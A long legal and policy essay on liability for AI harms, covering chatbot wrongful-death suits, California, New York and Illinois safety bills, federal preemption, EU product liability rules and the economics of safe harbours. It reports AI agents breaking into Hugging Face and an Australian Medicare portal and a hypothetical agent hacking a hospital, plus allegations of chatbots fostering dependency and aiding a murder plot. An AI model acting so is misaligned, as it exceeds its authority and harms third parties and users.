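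When the victim is a third party, the company can also blame the attacker. OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Under a 1976 California ruling, therapists may have to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens, but a chatbot company is not a therapist and a gunman may never name his victims. It might be easier to show that the victim was identifiable in a North Carolina suit from November 2026, which alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman plan to murder her husband (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

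Blaming Suzanne Adams's son for her death could save OpenAI money even if it loses the case. Suppose a jury values the losses from her death at $10 million, of which $1 million is economic, and assigns 70% of the fault to her son. If California's rules on dividing damages apply, OpenAI might have to pay all the economic losses but only 30% of the rest, for a total of $3.7 million. The bank could seek the other $6.3 million only from the son's estate. Much of the loss from an 83-year-old's death is likely to be non-economic, so this defence is worth more here than in a case about a young parent with a salary.

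### What California's autonomy law changes

California's section 1714.46, which began as AB 316, bars companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy. K&L Gates describes the aim as keeping "AI did it" from becoming a blanket defense. The law does not create a new claim or make the company automatically liable, so the injured person still has to prove that a defect or carelessness caused the injury.

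OpenAI could not escape the Raines' claim by arguing that nobody at the company chose ChatGPT's words and that the model alone was responsible. It could still argue that the reply was unforeseeable, though this may sound much like the forbidden defence. OpenAI could say "nobody could have predicted this reply" to dispute foreseeability, but not to blame the model instead of the company. Judges will have to separate the two arguments, perhaps through jury instructions.

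The law has probably had little effect on the chatbot suits so far, because OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a service or that Adam broke the terms of use without claiming that ChatGPT acted autonomously. The Raines might also have to argue over whether the law applies, since Adam died before it took effect. The law should matter more when an agent does something nobody asked it to do.

### When an agent breaks in

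In a lawsuit over the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI would have few of the defences it uses in the chatbot cases. It was running the agents itself, so it could not blame a customer or claim that someone had broken its terms of use. Computer logs make causation easier to trace than it is in a suicide, and a break-in looks much less like speech than a conversation does. The natural defence would be that the agents acted on their own, but California law forbids that defence. OpenAI could still argue that the breach was unforeseeable or that Hugging Face suffered only economic losses, for which negligence law offers limited recovery.

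Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. The public-interest group that sued wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and the eight states cite the incident as evidence that the company's products are unsafe. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa added a claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. These suits might lead to safer testing, but they are unlikely to establish what a developer owes the owner of a computer its agent breaks into.

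Another OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. The government did not learn of it until September, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In response, the government planned tighter regulation. No injury claim seems to have followed, perhaps because few people had losses worth suing over.

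Neither breach has therefore produced a ruling that would help the hospital in the flower-shop example. The closest cases are third-party claims against chatbot companies, but in those a person carried out the attack. A court could find OpenAI not liable to a gunman's victims and still hold a developer liable for a break-in by its own AI agent.

### Borrowing from the social media cases

Many of the arguments against OpenAI come from a decade-long fight over social media. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm founded in 2021 to sue over harm to young users, helped bring Garcia's suit and many of those in San Francisco. The chatbot complaints allege that features such as constant availability and flattery create dependency, much as earlier complaints alleged of endless feeds and notifications.

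This approach won a jury verdict in March 2026, when California jurors in *K.G.M.* found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The companies lost even though they had won the argument over products and services, and the judge had thrown out the product liability claims. In San Francisco, OpenAI could cite that judge's ruling and the families could point to the verdict as a reason to settle, though neither binds the judge there.

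The result suggests that being classified as a service may protect OpenAI less than it hopes. But the classification would still remove the claims that require OpenAI to justify its design, and some juries will find that a company was unlucky rather than careless.

The states have copied a different part of the campaign. In August 2026 Meta settled with state attorneys general over harm to teenagers. Two months later the eight states made similar claims against OpenAI, including that it manipulated users to keep them engaged and collected children's data without proper consent. Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, reports that the states are suing under consumer protection laws.

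That choice avoids most of OpenAI's defences. A claim that OpenAI lied about ChatGPT's safety hardly depends on whether the chatbot is a product or a service. Section 230 does not cover the company's own advertising, and the First Amendment gives false advertising little protection. The states also may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. OpenAI can still argue that its statements were true or too vague to mislead anyone. Because nine state courts are considering overlapping claims, the company has a strong reason to seek a joint settlement like Meta's, which would end the suits without a ruling on most of these questions.

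### Are the companies playing for rules?

Garcia's case looks like one that a repeat player would want to settle. It involved the death of a child, and the judge had rejected the main defences at an early stage. But Character Technologies had first tried to take the speech question to an appeals court, and by settling it gave up the chance to do so later. It may have feared that an appeals court would turn one judge's doubts into binding law, or it may simply have wanted to avoid a trial, as Tesla may have. The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company paid extra to avoid a precedent.

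OpenAI fought a much weaker claim in Georgia through to judgment. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it, and Walters could show no loss. OpenAI won in May 2025 without a trial, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm. Other developers can cite the written ruling, though it binds no other court.

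The two cases are consistent with selective settlement, because the strong claim was settled and the weak one was fought. But the defendants were different companies, and a company that only wanted to save money would probably have made the same choices. Starbuck's claims are another reason for caution, since Meta settled with him in 2025 over statements by its AI, while Google is still fighting his claims over similar ones.

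OpenAI is not publicly known to have settled any of the San Francisco death cases, even though several concern teenagers. This could mean that it wants a ruling that ChatGPT is a service, or equally that the cases are at an early stage. Its support for coordinating the cases is also ambiguous. Litigating before one judge costs less than litigating before a dozen and is less likely to produce conflicting rulings, but a single ruling against OpenAI could affect every case in the group. OpenAI also could not keep that judge from considering whether ChatGPT is a service by settling with one family, because 32 other suits raise the same question.

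The record is too short to show that AI developers are choosing which cases to settle and which to fight in order to get favorable precedents. Better evidence may come when the judge chooses cases to try first, as judges in large coordinated proceedings usually do. OpenAI could then settle the cases with the most damaging facts just before trial and let juries hear the others. Snap and TikTok settled with K.G.M. shortly before her trial, while Meta and YouTube went to trial and lost. If OpenAI repeatedly pays far more to settle a test case than the case seems to be worth, or keeps appealing when little money is at stake, saving money will be a less convincing explanation for its choices.

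## What have AI companies asked lawmakers to change?

A legislature can settle in one vote liability questions that may take trial and appeals courts years to decide, such as those in the families' San Francisco suits against OpenAI. AI companies and their trade groups have asked American lawmakers to keep new liability out of safety bills and to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In 2026 OpenAI also backed a bill that would have stopped many victims of an AI catastrophe from suing. By December 2026 the companies had largely kept new liability out of the main safety laws but had won neither immunity nor a federal ban on state rules.

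### California removes the damages

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep these models from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

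If a developer broke these rules, the state's attorney general could have sued it for damages, including punitive damages. If the violation had hurt someone or threatened public safety, the developer would also have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue but left their existing claims alone.

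It would also have stopped developers from using contracts to pass liability under the Act to customers, as OpenAI tries to do with other losses through the indemnity in its business terms. If a developer had split itself into several companies to escape liability, a court could have made all of them pay.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In July 2024, Anthropic asked the state to penalise developers only after harm had occurred, and to have courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Legislators adopted the second change and part of the first, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not endorse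 the opponents' complaints about liability.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, tried again in 2025 with SB 53. *SB 53 might actually pass*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes it as a "watered-down successor" and identifies liability for catastrophic harm as the most controversial part of the earlier bill. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. It imposes no duty of reasonable care and does not provide for damages.

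Legislators then weakened the bill further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for members before the vote, lists cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed independent audits and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. They also gave developers a defence for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

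The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, opposed SB 53. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. The committee's analysis does not link particular cuts to particular groups, so the evidence of influence is stronger for the industry's associations than for any one developer. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI began supporting it only once it looked likely to pass, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

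California did add some liability that year. Besides banning the defense that an AI system acted autonomously, it passed a law on companion chatbots that lets people injured by a violation sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation.

Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that the Chamber of Progress also urged New York Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, calling it "an eviction notice" for startups, although the bill's sponsors said it applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power. In December 2025, Hochul signed a revised version that no longer required audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* links this change to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

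### A shield against mass-casualty claims

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). Unlike SB 1047, it would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

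The shield would therefore have covered negligence. Suppose a developer skips a cheap test that would have shown its model could help someone make nerve gas, and an attacker uses the model to kill 200 people. Under ordinary law, the victims' families could argue that a reasonable company would have run the test. Under SB 3444, they would have had to show something like a conscious decision to ignore a serious risk, which is much harder to prove.

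In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and cybersecurity, and the bill set no minimum level of safety. Several details made the exchange even more favourable to developers:

- The developer had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. It could apparently have ignored its own plan for monitoring the model afterwards and kept the shield.
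- It needed no new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated.
- Complying with a similar law in another state counted as complying with this one. A developer that already followed California's SB 53 might have received the Illinois shield without doing anything more.

A developer with a protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept the same two substitutes for California's rules. The resemblance fits Cunningham's description of SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI", quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

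Under the threshold, a developer could have owed less for causing more harm. If a careless developer's agent shut down hospitals and seriously injured 99 patients, who each lost $10 million, the developer could owe $990 million. If the agent injured one more patient, the developer could owe nothing. The patient in the flower-shop example could still have sued, because a single injury is far below the threshold. The shield applied only to the rare, enormous claims that could bankrupt a developer, which Galanter's theory suggests it should most want to avoid.

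### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI testified for SB 3444 in April 2026. Its spokesperson said the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

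Legal experts were just as critical. Anat Lior told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low" because intent would be so hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators write bills that would increase developers' liability, called this bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Other experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

In mid-May OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, in written testimony that Transformer obtained, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it would bring state rules closer to emerging national standards. The company had been "silent" on the safe harbour, she wrote, and some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

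That explanation is hard to accept in full, because the shield was the bill's main provision and the safety documents were conditions for getting it. OpenAI may have cared more about the clauses that let it substitute federal or European commitments for state rules, since it had wanted those clauses for months. But supporting the bill for that reason would still help pass the rest of it, including the shield.

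The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows no vote on the bill. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

Anthropic's opposition is evidence that developers don't always act together to limit their liability, since it trains the same kind of models as OpenAI and would have received the same protection. But if the bill was going to fail anyway, Anthropic may have given up little by opposing it. Opposing the bill also suited a company that presents itself as the more cautious of the two.

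### What Illinois passed instead

Both companies supported a different bill, SB 315. It passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House unanimously the following week, and it became law in July. Like the California and New York laws, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Only Illinois, of the three states, requires annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

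Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act creates no private right to sue, but it preserves all existing rights and remedies, so victims of a catastrophe in Illinois can still bring a negligence claim, which SB 3444 would have blocked. Developers must publish redacted audit reports, which might help a claimant, but their incident reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests.

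SB 315 grew out of another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261), which Anthropic had supported. Munis reports that SB 3261 would have held developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. SB 315 has no such provision.

Late amendments also made clear that SB 315 created no civil liability. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* attributes the amendments to recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, the campaign group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. It does not identify who sought the liability amendment. Anthropic had opposed taking claims away from victims of a catastrophe, but it supported SB 315 even though the bill gave them no new claims.

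The trade groups got less of what they asked for. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the audits were premature because there were no certified auditors or settled safety standards. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained about the cost to startups, although the audit rule applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The amendments delayed the framework requirement by a year and clarified who could be an auditor, but they left the audits in the bill.

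Two other Illinois bills would have widened liability. The privacy group EPIC testified in May for HB 5044, which would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable for harm (EPIC, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A business that substantially changed the system could be liable as if it were the developer. Either bill would help families like those in San Francisco, who first have to argue about whether ChatGPT is a product. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who introduced the second bill, did not include its product liability rules in SB 315, which she also sponsored.

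| Bill | What it did to liability | Developers' positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Let the state seek damages and large penalties | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic obtained changes, then leaned in favour | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Penalties of up to $1 million, no damages | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI came round late | Law in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Blocked negligence claims for the largest harms | OpenAI supported it, then disowned the shield; Anthropic opposed it | No vote |
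| Illinois SB 3261 | Liability for harm to children | Anthropic supported it | Replaced by SB 315 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Penalties only; existing claims survive | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it | Law in 2026 |

OpenAI now wants other states to copy the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), lists the "essential elements" as a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. The list omits liability to injured people, and Lehane warns states against "policy creep". If states follow this advice, judges will still decide most questions of liability.

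### What Congress might override

AI companies have asked for more from the federal government than from most states. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to offer developers relief from the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the government. Google argued in its own submission that developers should not be responsible for misuse of their models, because they often have little or no knowledge of how others use them, or control over that use.

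The closest Congress has come to granting such relief was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Large technology companies lobbied for it, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it. The House text included "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI systems, but it made an exception for general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Most negligence claims would therefore probably have survived, but California's ban on defendants blaming an AI system's autonomy probably would not have, because it applies only to AI. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

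The White House sent Congress new recommendations in March 2026. It wanted to override state AI laws that it considered unduly burdensome, while letting states enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children. It also recommended barring states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models. This could affect the suit over the Florida State University shooting, in which OpenAI is already blaming the gunman. OpenAI could argue that damages are a penalty for the gunman's crime, and the victim's family could reply that they compensate for OpenAI's own carelessness. To make the statute clear, Congress would have to specify whether such damages count as a penalty.

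In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered to make some transparency rules mandatory in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. He worked on a draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Lehane called many of the draft's provisions "thoughtful and worthy of support". Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating separately with the White House in June to exchange some form of preemption for protections for children and against deepfakes.

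Injured people's ability to sue depends heavily on how such a bill defines state law. If it overrides only statutes written for AI, the hospital and its patient keep their ordinary claims. But a bill that overrides any state "requirement" about how developers design or test models may block those claims too, as the medical device statute blocked Charles Riegel's. Companies could therefore gain protection from lawsuits through a bill that its supporters describe as a way to replace a patchwork of state regulations.

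State laws may also mean that companies have to concede more in such a trade. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that after SB 315, safety campaigners will expect independent audits in any federal deal. On this view, companies that helped block earlier federal rules gave the states time to pass stricter ones. But the argument does not extend to liability, because none of the three state safety laws gives injured people a new claim that federal negotiators would have to match.

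Some members of Congress have proposed changing liability directly. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when a doctor, lawyer or other professional relies on their product and its error harms a client. Developers would have to publish information about how the model works and what it cannot do, and would lose the protection if they acted recklessly.

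The AI LEAD Act would instead widen liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. States could still pass stronger protections. In the San Francisco families' case, OpenAI may win on the question of whether its AI system is a product, which such a law would have already settled. Neither bill has passed.

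### Election money and friendly drafts

Andreessen Horowitz had given $115.5 million to the 2026 midterm elections by mid-May, more than any other donor, according to a New York Times analysis cited by Transformer. Over a two-year election cycle, that is about $58 million a year. Tobacco companies were spending roughly a quarter of that on their Tort Reform Project in 1995, or about half after adjusting for inflation. The comparison is loose because the firm also gives heavily to support cryptocurrency, and its AI spending covers all kinds of regulation, not only liability.

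Much of the AI industry's political money has gone through Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Its main funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent almost $1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman, and the first candidate it chose to oppose was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI has tried to distance itself from the group.

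Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. When Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for Congress, that group put $500,000 into a campaign against one of his rivals. Developers who disagree on policy are therefore funding opposing candidates, unlike the tobacco companies, which funded their campaign jointly.

This money is hard to connect to any particular liability rule. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz presumably wanted legislators to hesitate before writing strict AI bills, but the audit requirement in Illinois passed almost without opposition during the spending. Leading the Future's advocacy arm even announced support for SB 315 after it passed. Spending may have more effect in Congress, where a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work at least partly on AI and a single preemption clause could replace the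 rules of 50 states.

Companies can also influence a bill by offering to help write it. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an NPR investigation, reports that Google has helped draft state chatbot laws while pushing for loopholes. It also finds that technology companies more broadly are trying to word the rules to exempt some of their key products. Such an exemption can also help a company in court, because the company can tell a jury that it broke no rule. Legislators have reason to accept this help because few of them have staff who know how a chatbot works. But California's lawmakers took Anthropic's advice on SB 1047 and still passed a bill that most large developers opposed.

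### Europe withdraws one law and keeps another

In September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Liability Directive, whose rules each member state would have had to write into its own law. It would have made negligence claims easier to prove. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, and could have presumed a company careless if it refused.

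The proposal also contained a rebuttable presumption about causation. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, and that this had probably affected what the AI system did, the company would sometimes have had to disprove the causal connection. For systems that were not high-risk, this applied only if a court thought that proving the connection would be excessively difficult. The flower shop's agent, used for delivering bouquets, would probably not have counted as high-risk. The hospital would still have had a good argument for the presumption, because only the developer could explain why its model had used the leaked password.

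Technology trade groups argued that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive was unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the EU's new rules on defective products. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who led its work on the directive, blamed industry lobbying. Lobbying may be part of the explanation, but some governments and other members of the Parliament had also doubted that the directive was needed. Some observers linked the decision to a speech in Paris on the day of the announcement, in which US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology regulation. The Commission must have prepared its plans before the speech, although American objections were already well known.

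The industry had less success with the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, an early draft of which tobacco companies had hoped to change. Software trade groups resisted treating stand-alone software as a product, but the new directive does so and includes AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. European courts will therefore not need to decide whether software is a product or a service, as judges in California have had to.

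The new directive also gives claimants much of the help with evidence that the withdrawn proposal offered. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court will presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a lot for AI models whose developers do not fully understand them.

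If the break-in had happened in Europe, the injured patient could claim against the developer under these rules, even if the developer was American. The developer could not use its terms to exclude or limit the claim. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so it could apply to some chatbot cases. But only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover property used solely for professional purposes, so the hospital would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim under national law, without the help the withdrawn directive might have given.

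## Do safe harbours buy safety or only remove liability?

A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions. One example was the Illinois bill that would have blocked many mass-casualty claims. Supporters describe such rules as a trade: a company takes precautions it might otherwise have skipped, and in return it gets protection from lawsuits. Injured people lose part of their claims as a result, so whether the trade is worthwhile depends largely on what the company must do to qualify.

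### From immunity to insurance

The U.S. Senate bill *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would give AI developers immunity from claims when licensed professionals use their products to serve clients, even if the claimant could prove carelessness. To qualify, a developer would first have to publish a model card describing the training data, tests, known limits and safeguards. It would also have to publish the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions the model receives and any guiding document behind its training. It could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety. The developer would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or finding a serious new fault, but it would lose immunity for a late update only if the delay caused the harm.

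Those disclosures are more demanding than the "high-level summary" in the Illinois bill. But the RISE Act sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer that accurately described a carelessly built product could qualify for the safe harbour. The Act would not help the developer in the flower-shop example, because arranging flowers is not a learned profession. The bill was still in a Senate committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

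A conclusive defence defeats a claim once the defendant proves a particular fact, such as holding a certificate. California's SB 813 initially offered such a defence, in March 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a model was certified when it injured someone, nobody would have owed damages for the injury unless they had acted intentionally. The committee imagined a taxi company that notices serious faults in a certified driving system, sends its cars out anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer. Michigan's former law on approved drugs worked similarly, but the approval came from a federal agency.

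After that criticism, the bill's author replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. A claimant could have overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A presumption that gives way to contrary evidence may add little legal protection, because the claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The certificate might have mattered more in practice, because the jury would have heard that a state-approved body had certified the model.

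By January 2026 the presumption had disappeared from the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The version that became law in September, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires a state agency to develop by January 2028 a system for designating expert auditors. Developers do not have to use them. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court would probably have treated the audit that way anyway, so the law offers developers almost no protection, though the bill had offered near-total protection a year and a half earlier.

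A bill that protects developers from lawsuits is not always the developers' idea. The big AI companies' trade groups had not asked for the original version of this bill. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, as did the Consumer Attorneys of California. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet complained about vague criteria or the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

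The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, creates a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". But only the attorney general can bring a case under the chapter, and it mostly forbids deliberate wrongs, such as designing an AI system to encourage suicide. The presumption therefore matters little, and it does not extend to a negligence suit by someone like the hospital. A less noticed clause may be more useful, because it protects a defendant from liability under the chapter for a violation that it discovers through its own testing, or through an internal review if it substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The defendant also gets 60 days to fix a problem before the state can sue.

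A liability cap still lets people bring claims but limits the total payout. The best-known American example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed to encourage private investment in nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In return for the cap, the industry must carry insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), each site has $500 million of primary cover, and if an accident costs more, each of the 95 covered reactors owes up to $158 million, whichever plant had the accident. That makes $15.5 billion in total, or about $16.3 billion with a surcharge, and the industry owes nothing beyond it. Congress extended the scheme in 2024 for another 40 years. For comparison, the Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, including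 the cleanup.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Catastrophic Liability* that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. The nuclear example only weakly supports this, because American law requires reactor operators to have a federal licence and insurance. Five AI developers on the nuclear industry's terms would also raise only $1.29 billion between them. To match the nuclear fund, each would have to promise about $3 billion.

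### What an $8 million precaution is worth

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a $2 billion harm, and a precaution costing $8 million would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution prevents $20 million of expected harm, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm would take the precaution. Legal rules change how much of that $20 million the developer saves. Assume for simplicity that every victim sues and that lawsuits cost nothing.

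Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer 1% × $2 billion = $20 million in expected liability. If a presumption halves claimants' chance of winning, whether or not the developer took the precaution, the saving falls to $10 million. That still exceeds the precaution's $8 million cost, but if the presumption cut their chance by more than 60%, the developer would skip the precaution. It would also skip it if liability were capped at $500 million, because the saving would be only $5 million. If the developer can earn a complete shield by publishing a document, the precaution saves it nothing, because it owes nothing either way.

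If the accident would also drive away customers worth $400 million, the precaution is worth $4 million more to the developer under every rule. That is enough to make it worth taking under the cap, but not under the document shield. Bankruptcy has the opposite effect. A developer with only $600 million cannot lose more than that, so even under strict liability the precaution is worth just $6 million to it.

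The table shows what the precaution saves the developer. It takes the precaution if the figure is above $8 million.

| Rule | Developer that can pay in full | The same, with $400m of customers at risk | Developer with only $600m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20m | $24m | $6m |
| Presumption that halves claimants' success | $10m | $14m | $3m |
| $500m cap | $5m | $9m | $5m |
| Shield for publishing a document | $0 | $4m | $0 |
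| Shield only for those who take this precaution | $40m | $44m | $12m |

The last row is the best argument for safe harbours. Under that rule, a developer that skips the precaution faces strict liability, with expected damages of 2% × $2 billion = $40 million. If it takes the precaution, it owes nothing. This makes the precaution worth twice as much to the developer as under strict liability alone, and even the developer with $600 million will pay for it.

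This works only if whoever writes the conditions knows about the precaution. The shield also gives the developer no reason to do anything more. If its engineers later found a $1 million fix that would halve the remaining risk, the fix would prevent $10 million of expected harm but save the developer nothing. The victims of any accident would bear the whole $2 billion loss.

Negligence works similarly, since a company that meets the standard of care owes nothing. Ramakrishnan relies on this to argue that negligence handles catastrophic risks better than strict liability. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm. A $10 million safety programme would cut the chance from 2% to 1%, and a $50 million programme would cut it to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the cheaper programme, because the other costs $40 million more and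 reduces its expected liability by only $25 million (0.5% of its $5 billion in assets). If courts treated the $50 million programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because the cheaper programme would leave it with $60 million in expected costs ($10 million for the programme and $50 million in liability).

Negligence also gives the developer some incentive to adopt the third programme. Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive is significant, but on his own numbers it is not enough. Even if courts demanded the third programme, which would cost $200 million, the developer would still do better to stop at the first and risk bankruptcy. He accepts that no liability rule fully solves this problem.

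Compulsory insurance could help more. Suppose the law made the developer with $600 million insure against the full $2 billion harm. An insurer that could check for the $8 million precaution would charge about $20 million less if the developer had taken it. But insurers usually set prices from long records of past losses, and hardly any such records exist for AI.

### Should experts decide in advance?

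Courts decide what counted as reasonable care only after someone is hurt. Fathom considers this acceptable for speeding drivers but not for AI, where jurors with no technical training may have to judge which tests a company should have run ten years earlier. Fathom argues that by then the field will have changed so much that developers will learn little from the verdict about what to do next. It wants experts to set the standard beforehand and keep updating it.

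In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who was a fellow at Fathom, proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies. Developers could choose to join one, and those that met its heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over misuse by their customers. This protection is narrower than that in the first version of SB 813, which covered nearly everything short of intentional harm. The developer of the flower shop's agent would struggle to claim customer misuse, because the employee asked only for deliveries and the agent broke into the hospital by itself.

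The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers might compete for business by lowering their standards, with no penalty except losing their designation. In the worked example, a certifier that left the $8 million precaution off its checklist would turn the best shield in the table into the worst. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The consumer attorneys' simpler answer was to let a company show the jury that it had met a good standard, as it already can, and let the jury decide whether the standard was good enough. California's final law is close to that.

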